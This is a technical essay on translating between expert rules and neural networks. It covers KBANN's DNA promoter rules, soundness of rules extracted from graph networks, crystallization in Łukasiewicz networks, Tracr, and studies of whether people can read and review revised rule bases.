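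For these networks, the translation is exact in both directions, which KBANN never achieved. But exactness guarantees only that the rules and the network give the same outputs for the same facts, not that the rules keep their wording or arrangement. The hidden numbers have no names, so an intermediate conclusion such as *minus-35* would appear in the result only if it were an output. The guarantee also doesn't link a revised rule to the clause it came from.

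The ban on negative weights also limits what the rules can express. The stock theory recommends a purchase only if there is no product liability. A network without negative weights cannot represent this condition unless someone supplies "no product liability" as a separate fact.

### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Most graph networks have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested R-GCN, a popular design that sums over neighbors. They trained it on graphs to which a program had added the consequences of simple rules such as "S(x, y) if R(x, y)". On one dataset, the network was 99.66 percent accurate, yet they proved that no Datalog rule was sound for it. The same was true of every R-GCN they trained in the standard way.

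The proof relies on a sum having no upper limit. Suppose a rule's condition contributes 5 to an output with a threshold of 1, and each neighbor of some unrelated kind subtracts 0.01. With 400 such neighbors the output still meets the threshold, but with 401 it falls below, even though the rule's condition still holds. If extra neighbors can lower an output without limit, every rule for that output has a counterexample. Morris and colleagues found this was true of every output of the standard networks.

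The researchers conclude that high accuracy may not show that a network has learned the rules behind its data. That is fair, but soundness is a very strict test. A graph in which one thing has hundreds of peculiar neighbors counts as much as a realistic graph, and the proof shows that a counterexample exists without showing that it would come up in practice. A rule that held for every graph with up to 50 neighbors per thing could still be usable. They list looser definitions of soundness as future work.

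By contrast, when the researchers set every negative weight to zero during training, accuracy on the same dataset was 99.67 percent, and 98 percent of the rules used to generate the data were sound for the network. Networks trained this way also had thousands of other sound rules, but most of the longer ones are probably shorter rules with an unnecessary condition added, because adding a condition to a sound rule always produces another sound rule. On the datasets where the researchers checked both lengths, these networks had roughly 100 sound rules with two conditions for every one with a single condition.

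The restriction hurt performance when the data also contained exceptions. For another dataset, the researchers mixed simple rules with rules of the form "T(x, y) if R(x, y) and not S(y, z)". They also trained intermediate versions, which set small weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs could not decrease when new facts were added.

| Network | Outputs that new facts cannot lower | Accuracy | Rules without negation that the network learned soundly |
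|---|---|---|---|
| Standard R-GCN | 0% | 89.0% | 0% |
| Target above 0% | 9% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Target above 25% | 27% | 71.1% | 8% |
| Target above 50% | 55% | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 100% | 66.9% | 52% |

The most restricted network lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, and about half of the simple rules were still not sound for it. For a theory with many exceptions, this could be too much accuracy to lose in order to get a proof.

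Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that a network which averages over neighbors can derive U for a thing exactly when at least half of its neighbors are U. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", cannot express this comparison, so no extraction program can find an equivalent set of first-order rules for that network.

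Averaging also restricts which rules can be sound. For example, the rule "x is a full professor if x advises at least three doctoral students" might be sound for an averaging network without negative weights. If x has three doctoral students and a million other advisees about whom nothing is known, the rule still applies, so the network must still predict that x is a full professor. But the doctoral students now hardly affect the average. The prediction must therefore depend on x having any advisees at all, so the much cruder rule "x is a full professor if x advises someone" must also be sound. Morris and Horrocks prove that this happens to every sound rule in a large class of rules without negation.

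Some of the extracted rules were absurd. On a benchmark about universities, the networks had on average two sound rules with no conditions, such as "everything is a publication". They had also learned that all graduate students are research assistants, along with the more reasonable rule that all research assistants are graduate students. These networks, which could not use negative weights, were still 91.5 percent accurate, compared with 97.1 percent for networks that could. On some other benchmarks, banning negative weights improved accuracy, so the effect depends on the data.

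When no short rule explains a prediction, Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound one by fully describing the surroundings of the thing the prediction is about. On the university data, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Trying short rules first reduced the average to 11. The short rules, which had at most four conditions, explained all but 22 of about 1,990 correct predictions. If both figures cover the same predictions, the rules for the other 22 must have averaged hundreds of conditions, which makes them sound but too long for anyone to want to read.

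Other researchers accept approximate rules to get shorter ones. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, first find a minimal sufficient set of facts for each prediction. They then train decision trees on these sets and read general rules from the trees. The rules are compact and have high fidelity. But a decision tree generalizes from examples, so starting from exact explanations does not guarantee that the final rules are sound.

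### Units that are logical connectives

A network could avoid extraction if every unit were already a logical connective. IBM researchers proposed Logical Neural Networks on this principle in 2020. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes each unit as a conjunction, a disjunction or a negation, with trainable weights between 0 and 1. The network is arranged like the formulas it represents, so names, clause boundaries and dependencies all have a fixed place in it.

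The weights make the connectives less definite than their labels. One way to write a weighted conjunction of x and y is

max(0, 1 − u(1 − x) − v(1 − y))

where u and v are the weights. If both are 1, the result is 1 only when x and y are both fully true. If u falls to 0.3, a false x lowers the result only to 0.7. The unit is still called "and", but it has nearly stopped requiring x. Limits on the weights can prevent this, at the cost of restricting what training can correct. Without them, the reader has to interpret the numbers, as with RAPTURE's certainty factors.

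Łukasiewicz networks remove the fractional weights. They use a logic with degrees of truth from 0 to 1, in which

not a = 1 − a

a and b = max(0, a + b − 1)

a or b = min(1, a + b)

A unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The bias is added here, whereas in KBANN it is a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, with p positive and n negative weights, the unit is exactly a conjunction when its bias is 1 − p and exactly a disjunction when its bias is n. Inputs with negative weights are negated in the formula.

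For example, *buy-stock* has a weight of 1 from *increased-demand*, a weight of −1 from *product-liability* and a bias of 0. Its output is exactly 1 when there is demand and no liability, and exactly 0 in the other three cases. The shortfalls that build up in KBANN's units do not arise here, so a rule base of any depth translates exactly.

The exact reading excludes the kind of rule that helped most with promoters. A unit with three positive weights is an "and" if its bias is −2 and an "or" if it is 0. With a bias of −1, it is active when at least two of the three conditions hold, which is neither. Leandro (2018), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics using Linear Neural Networks*, gives an equivalent example with one negated condition. It has no exact reading as a single connective, and his method offers three different approximations. Written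 with a, b and c for the three conditions, they are:

- c or (a and b)
- c and (a or b)
- a and (b or c)

Each of the three formulas is wrong for one of the eight combinations of true and false. The method normally keeps the formula closest to the unit, but for true-or-false inputs all three are equally close, so the choice would be arbitrary. A network can represent "any two of three" exactly if it has a separate unit for each pair, but that is the same expansion into ordinary clauses that made EITHER's promoter theories grow.

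### Crystallization and its failures

Ordinary training produces fractional weights, and Leandro calls the process of driving them to whole numbers crystallization. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* compares three ways to do it:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training uses information about the curvature of the error to take large, well-aimed steps. It may settle on weights that are not close to whole numbers.
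- Straight-through estimation keeps a fractional copy of every weight but runs the network with rounded ones. Weights between −⅓ and ⅓ become 0, and the rest become −1 or 1. Training updates the fractional copies as if the rounding had not happened.
- Proximal regularization adds two penalties to the error. One pushes weights toward zero, and the other is meant to attract them to −1, 0 or 1.

The second penalty is proportional to w²(1 − w²), which is zero at all three targets and largest near 0.71. But it becomes negative when a weight exceeds 1, so minimizing it pushes the weight even higher, and only the final clipping brings it back to 1.

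All three methods also apply a smoothing function near the end of training, in four steps of increasing strength. According to the paper, this function approaches ordinary rounding, but it is biased toward zero. If no training took place between the steps, a weight of 0.8 would end at 0.99, while a weight of 0.7 would go to 0.79, 0.81, 0.69 and finally 0.14. The second weight would then round to 0, and its condition would be missing from the final formula. That formula describes the rounded network exactly, but the rounding itself can change the rule.

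The researcher ran each method ten times on six datasets. The version of Levenberg–Marquardt tested includes shortcut links, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the output. Each combining unit has two inputs with weights fixed at 1, so its bias alone determines whether it is an "and" or an "or". The shortcuts helped on the heart disease dataset, where the weights reached whole numbers in nine of ten runs with them and in none without them.

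| Dataset | Accuracy, Levenberg–Marquardt | Runs that crystallized | Accuracy, straight-through | Accuracy, proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 of 10 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 of 10 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 of 10 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 of 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 0 of 10 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

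The other two methods are designed to crystallize and did so in every run, but their accuracy was poor. On every dataset but MONK-1, proximal training collapsed to a network that gives the same answer for every case, and the best method often did little better than that. The programs in the 1991 comparison did better on average on each of the first two MONKS problems. On a heart-disease problem, Craven and Shavlik's networks and the trees extracted from them were both more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the best method here. The comparison is rough because the training and test conditions differed, but an exact reading appears to require a large loss of accuracy.

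Whole-number weights also do not guarantee a readable formula, since the biases may still fall between "and" and "or". According to the paper, only one run in all the experiments on real data produced a formula that needed no approximation. This was a Levenberg–Marquardt run on MONK-3, which converged in six steps and reached 97.2 percent accuracy:

monk if not (body-shape or jacket-color)

The paper wrongly attributes the remaining 2.8 percent to deliberately mislabeled examples, since the 1991 benchmark has noise only in its training set. Under the two correct rules for MONK-3, a case is a monk if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. If the formula's two terms mean an octagonal body and a blue jacket, it expresses only the first rule. It then misclassifies octagonal cases with a green jacket and a sword, which are 12 of the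 432 cases, or 2.8 percent. So the formula describes the network perfectly, but the network learned only the first rule.

Even the formula that generated the data can be hard to recover. In another test, the researcher produced complete, noise-free truth tables from two short Łukasiewicz formulas. Levenberg–Marquardt training recovered one formula exactly in five of ten runs and the other in only one.

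The paper also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of the 22 available features. By the conditions given above, each of its three units is an exact conjunction, although the paper does not count it among the exact ones:

disease = not (not pressure and not depression and not vessels) and not (heart-rate and not vessels and not asymptomatic)

Here *pressure* is resting blood pressure, *depression* is a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, *vessels* is the number of narrowed vessels and *heart-rate* is the highest rate reached. All are on a scale from 0 to 1, except *asymptomatic*, which is 0 or 1. The formula is 85 percent accurate on the test patients. But it cannot come from the ten proximal runs in the table, which all scored 60.0 percent, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what a user should expect from the method.

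A doctor who can check the formula's arithmetic for every patient can still misread the general rule. The paper explains that a patient counts as diseased when neither group of healthy signs is present. For a patient with no narrowed vessels, ordinary symptoms, a *pressure* of 0.5, a *depression* of 0.1 and a *heart-rate* of 0.4, each group has a truth value of 0.4. This is below the cutoff of 0.5, so by that explanation the patient would be diseased. The formula instead gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which means "healthy", because this logic adds the truth values of the two groups.

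Łukasiewicz networks thus preserve the AND/OR form better than any method described so far, and a reader can follow the dependencies from unit to unit. The experiments do not test the other kinds of structure, because training starts from small random weights rather than an expert's rules. An expert could insert a formula exactly, but crystallization could make its names and clauses readable again only if they survived training. Reasoning shortcuts are also possible with an exact formula, since a unit can be a perfect conjunction and still stand for the wrong concept. In an earlier paper, Leandro counts it as an advantage that hidden units need no interpretation in the terms of the problem.

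### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers at DeepMind released Tracr in 2023 to provide test cases for methods that try to explain neural networks. It covers the first half of the round trip, from rules to network, for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. It calculates the weights from the program, so the network needs no training.

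The compiled network gives each variable of the program its own set of activations, which later layers use. The named variables and their dependencies therefore have known locations, and whoever compiled the network can trace each part back to a line of the program. A conclusion from an expert's rule could be one of these variables. The method limits what can be expressed, because the program has to fit RASP's operations and the vocabulary and maximum input length have to be specified in advance.

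Recovering a program from compiled weights is much easier than recovering one from a trained network, because the compiler always arranges the weights in the same way. Nothing in training preserves that arrangement. For example, a compiled network might store two variables, a and b, in separate activations. Another network could store a + b and a − b instead, and its later layers could recover a by adding the two and halving the result. Both networks would give the same answers, so their training error would be the same. A decompiler that looks for each variable in its own activation would fail on the second network, even though both networks implement the same program.

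## Checking a revised rule base

After a round trip, someone has to decide whether to accept the new rules. The reviewer will often be one of the experts who wrote the old ones, and needs to establish:

- what changed in each clause
- which training examples caused the change
- whether each term still means what its name suggests
- whether the rules describe the system that people will use

A program that edits clauses directly can list its changes, and PTR can also show which examples lowered a clause's weight. KBANN keeps no such list. Its training adjusts a large share of the weights after every example, so no single example is responsible for a new rule. A reviewer can partly check whether some doubtful examples led to a rule by leaving them out, retraining the network and seeing whether the same rule comes back.

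### Will people use the rules or the network?

If a laboratory discards the network, the extracted rules only have to be accurate and readable, with terms that mean what they seem to mean. But if it keeps using the network and treats the rules as documentation, the rules also have to match what the network does. Otherwise, an expert who approves the rules hasn't approved the system the laboratory is using.

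Researchers usually judged extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if different training runs produce rules that classify new cases alike. Zhou, who distinguished rules meant to replace a network from rules meant to describe it, recommends ignoring fidelity in the first case and the rules' accuracy in the second. By that standard, MofN's promoter rules, which repeated few of the networks' mistakes, are much better as a replacement for the networks than as a description of them.

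Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of model. They started with classifiers that each consist of a single equation, including one for loan default that multiplies 42 features together. Few people could read such an equation, even though nothing in it is hidden, so the researchers simplified the equations in stages. The loan equation became a rule about whether seven features are high or low. Across four financial datasets, fidelity to the original equation could fall faster than predictive performance, so a simple rule could still classify well without reproducing the original model.

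Lumadjeng and colleagues tested each simplified form itself as a classifier, so their results apply to the rule as written. KBANN's users can do the same. Since MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks, a laboratory that switched to the rules would lose little except the network's graded outputs, which show how close a sequence came to the cutoff.

### One binding-site clause before and after

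One of the experts' four clauses for *minus-10* requires T at position −13, A at −12, A at −10 and T at −8. After training, Towell and Shavlik extracted this rule:

minus-10 if 3.8 × (matches with the original four nucleotides) + 3.0 × (matches with G at −13 and C at −10) − 3.0 × (matches with A at −13 and T at −10) > 10

They point out that biologists already used a similar format, the weight matrix, which gives every nucleotide a score at every position. In that format the rule is easier to check:

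| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| −12 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

The reader adds the four scores, and the rule holds if the total is above 10. All four original nucleotides give 15.2. Any three of them give 11.4, so the rule normally still holds with one mismatch. But if the mismatch is an A at −13 or a T at −10, the penalty lowers the total to 8.4 and the rule fails. Two matches give only 7.6, although a G at −13 or a C at −10 can raise that to 10.6, enough for the rule to hold, if no penalty applies.

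Four positions allow 256 combinations of nucleotides. Working through them all gives these counts:

| Matches with the original clause | Possible combinations | Combinations the new rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 54 | 15 |
| 0 or 1 | 189 | 0 |

The original clause accepted one of the 256 possible combinations, and the new rule accepts 26, or about one in ten. More than half of those 26 match only two of the four nucleotides the experts specified, which is hard to see from the formula.

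A biologist could easily assess the tolerance for one mismatch using published collections of promoters, which would show how often each position varies. The other changes have no counterpart in the original clause, which contained no penalties and did not mention G at −13 or C at −10. Those two nucleotides now count almost as much as the correct ones.

The penalties have at least three possible explanations. An A at −13 or a T at −10 may interfere with the binding of RNA polymerase, which a laboratory could test by changing those nucleotides. The penalties may instead help to separate this unit from its neighbors, which match TATAAT at slightly different starting points. A sequence has an A at −13 if TATAAT starts at −14, and a T at −10 if it starts at −12. The penalties may also be a coincidence, which is a real risk with so few training sequences.

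The rule does not help a reviewer choose among these explanations. Counting the nucleotides at −13 and −10 in the promoters and the other sequences would at least show how much support the penalties have. An extraction program could print such counts beside each rule.

The reviewer also has to know which version of the rule is in use. In their earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik printed a rule with the same three groups and weights, plus two groups with weights of 1.0 and −1.0. The longer rule accepts 18 combinations instead of 26, and the two versions disagree on 12. For example, only the longer rule accepts G at −13, A at −12, C at −10 and A at −8, a combination that totals 10.8 and contains just one of the experts' four nucleotides.

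Even a rule without weights can be easy to misread. Another of the extracted *minus-10* rules requires at least two of C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7. It also excludes A or G at −12, anything but A at −11, and C or G at −7. These exclusions make the A compulsory, although the first part alone would allow any two of the three. Only three of the 64 combinations pass: C, A and T; C, A and A; and T, A and T. The experts' clause required a T at −12. The new rule accepts a T there only with a T at −7, but accepts a C with either T or A at −7. A biologist would probably want to know why the new rule favours C at −12.

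### The missing conformation rules

Extraction can also reveal something useful to a biologist. The experts' top rule was "promoter if contact and conformation", where *conformation* stood for nucleotides thought to twist the DNA so that the two binding sites line up. In the extracted theory, the rule is "promoter if minus-10 and minus-35". The four *conformation* clauses are gone. The term *contact* is gone too, but its loss is harmless because it required both binding sites, which is now the whole definition of a promoter.

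Towell and Shavlik concluded that nucleotides outside the binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. This is obvious in the extracted rules, but a reader of the trained network would have had to find it among some 3,000 links. The finding does not seem to be an artifact of MofN, since EITHER and PTR also dropped *conformation*, and LINUS seldom used it.

However, all these programs learned from the same 106 sequences, so their agreement mostly confirms that *conformation* does not help to classify this dataset. The clauses may also have expressed the hypothesis badly. One requires 17 particular nucleotides, which would occur together by chance in about one in 17 billion sequences. And Koudelka, Harrison and Ptashne's 1987 paper, which Towell and Shavlik cite for the hypothesis, is about how two viral proteins, not RNA polymerase, bind to DNA. Still, training could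 have loosened the *conformation* clauses as it loosened those for the binding sites, but the network learned to disregard them instead. This is reasonable evidence against the experts' version of the hypothesis and weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself.

### Can people read these rules?

Towell and Shavlik called their rules "human comprehensible" in the abstract of the 1993 paper, and the quotation marks are theirs. They based this on counts of rules and conditions and on their own reading, and reported no test with other readers. This was normal at the time and for years afterwards. Zhou wrote in 2004 that the field measured comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Towell and Shavlik described the promoter rules as "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network, and said they were "not completely satisfied with their comprehensibility".

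More recent experiments have tested whether people can use rules and weights. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the largest of those discussed here. Rawshan, Wang and Lim trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms or wines from six attributes and recruited 340 people online. Some participants saw the network explained as a small decision tree, others as a list of weights, and a third group as a mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's answer 40 times, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others, and then tried 40 times to reverse its answer by changing one attribute.

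Participants who could see the decision tree predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9 percent for both, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People who had learned from weights did about as well with the explanation hidden as with it visible. Neither format was better overall. For mushrooms, the tree helped more, with 78.7 percent correct against 65.6 percent for weights when the explanation was visible. For wine, people remembered the weights better, scoring 72.3 percent with the explanation hidden against 63.9 percent for the tree. Rawshan and colleagues say this is partly because the wine attributes combine in a more nearly additive way.

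These results give some support to MofN's weighted rules, since promoter patterns also seem to work largely by adding up matches, and a reviewer can look at the rules while working. But even the best group, which used a tree at most three questions deep, got more than a fifth of its predictions wrong. The explanations agreed with the network in 90 percent of cases, so someone who applied them perfectly would have scored 90 percent.

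Reversing the network's answer was much harder. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. Biologists face the same kind of task when they ask which mutation would disable a promoter. The participants were not experts in either subject, but the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a simple test of whether they understood the explanations.

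Unequal weights may be a particular problem when people apply rules by hand. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, argue that doctors can remember, apply and check a list more reliably if every condition counts for one point. Point values such as +5 and −3 require more mental arithmetic and may lead to more errors under time pressure. By this standard, "at least three of these five" is a good rule, and the weighted *minus-10* rule is a poor one. The argument may apply less to a reviewer at a desk, who has more time than a doctor at a bedside and can use a computer.

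Removing the weights can change the decision. Lumadjeng and colleagues give an example with three signs of credit risk: high use of available credit, short employment and low age. A weighted scorecard gives them 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with at least 6. An unweighted version flags anyone with two of the three signs. A young applicant with short employment and low credit use has two signs but only 4 points, so only the unweighted version flags this person. In a test with finance professionals and AI researchers, simpler forms seemed easier to read, but people from different professions preferred different forms.

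Conditions that carry equal points can also differ in importance. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give a checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, in which any two of four conditions put a patient in the high-risk group. One condition is lung function at or below 50 percent of the predicted value, and another is lung function at or below 30 percent. A patient at 25 percent meets both, so this one measurement is enough to put them in the high-risk group. The reader has to notice this overlap, just as they have to notice that A is compulsory in the *minus-10* rule.

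Several smaller or older studies suggest what else makes rules hard to read:

- In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 extracted rules, each with one to three conditions. They completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average, mostly correctly. They took longer when they had to search for and compare several rules, and one participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold.
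- For *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), researchers sent a survey to 70 students. Readers made the most mistakes with rules in an "else-if" order, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. KBANN's rules have no such order, which is a point in their favor.
- In the user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people rated a decision tree and a list of rules as easier to use and interpret than a small neural network. They also worked faster with them.

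This last comparison supports Towell and Shavlik's claim that their rules were clearer than the network, but a network is a low standard for clarity. Rules can be nearly as opaque. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that learns which side of the line y = x a point is on. Because each test uses only one coordinate, the tree needs a great many if-then rules to express this simple idea, and a person would learn no more from them than from a network's weights.

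Experts may also be poor judges of what is readable. *STL* (2023) examined whether people can check a system's behavior from temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. The evidence suggested that such rules are not inherently readable, and that specialists in formal methods overestimate how readable they are. Towell and Shavlik were in a similar position when they judged how readable their own notation was.

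None of these experiments had experts compare an old rule base with a revised one, which is the reviewer's main job. The slow comparisons in the RuleMatrix study suggest that comparing two rule bases may be harder than reading either one alone.

### Keeping track of the changes

Reviewers should be told when a term's meaning has changed. Towell and Shavlik recommended that, at a minimum, the system flag rules for review when training has greatly changed a unit's meaning. The rate of agreement between the old and new versions of a rule can understate this change, so a better measure would ignore the cases that both versions reject. For example, the old and new versions of the *minus-10* rule agree on 231 of the 256 combinations, or 90 percent, mainly because both reject most of them. But the old version accepted only one of the 26 combinations that the new one accepts.

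Such a flag cannot show whether the change improved the rule, since a rule that was too strict should accept more cases after revision. To check whether *minus-10* still identifies a binding site, the reviewer needs sequences in which experiments have located the site. Units that KBANN added without a rule need a different kind of review, because they have no earlier meaning to compare with the current one.

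If the network stays in use, the reviewer also needs a list of the cases where its answer differs from the rules' answer, showing both answers and the correct one. For the 106 promoter sequences, this list would probably fit on a page. It should include sequences that were not used in training or extraction. The list is more useful than a single fidelity percentage because it shows where the rules are unreliable.

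A general impression of the extracted rules is not enough, because a reviewer could understand their main pattern and still be unaware of the cases where the network departs from it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests how this could happen. It varied how many of an AI system's explanations were correct and asked people to describe the rule behind the system's decisions. Fourteen people identified the rule when all the explanations were correct, 17 when 85 percent were, four when 70 percent were, and two when 55 percent were. People could therefore learn the main rule even when about one explanation in seven was wrong. The explanations highlighted parts of the input and did not consist of rules, so the figures may not carry over to KBANN.

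Each new rule should include a reference to the clause it came from. KBANN could easily add these references, since it builds the network from the clauses, but the promoter rules that Towell and Shavlik published have none. The four *minus-10* rules are also out of their original order, so a reader has to match them to the old clauses by their nucleotides.

The table below does this for five of the eight binding-site clauses. The last two columns give the share of random sequences each version accepts, assuming all four nucleotides are equally common.

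| Original clause | Extracted rule | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus-35: TTG, any nucleotide, then CA, from −36 | unchanged | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| minus-35: CTTGAC from −37 | any three of the same nucleotides, leaving out the T at −36 | 1 in 4,096 | about 1 in 10 |
| minus-35: TTGAC from −36 | three weighted groups | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10 |
| minus-10: T at −13, A at −12, A at −10, T at −8 | three weighted groups | 1 in 256 | about 1 in 10 |
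| minus-10: T at −12, A at −11, T at −7 | A at −11, with C or T at −12 and T or A at −7, but not T with A | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 21 |

A record like this would let a reviewer skip the unchanged clause and concentrate on the others, especially the rule that replaced CTTGAC. That rule has no weights and is the easiest of the changed rules to read, but it accepts more than 400 times as many sequences as the original clause, the largest change in the table.
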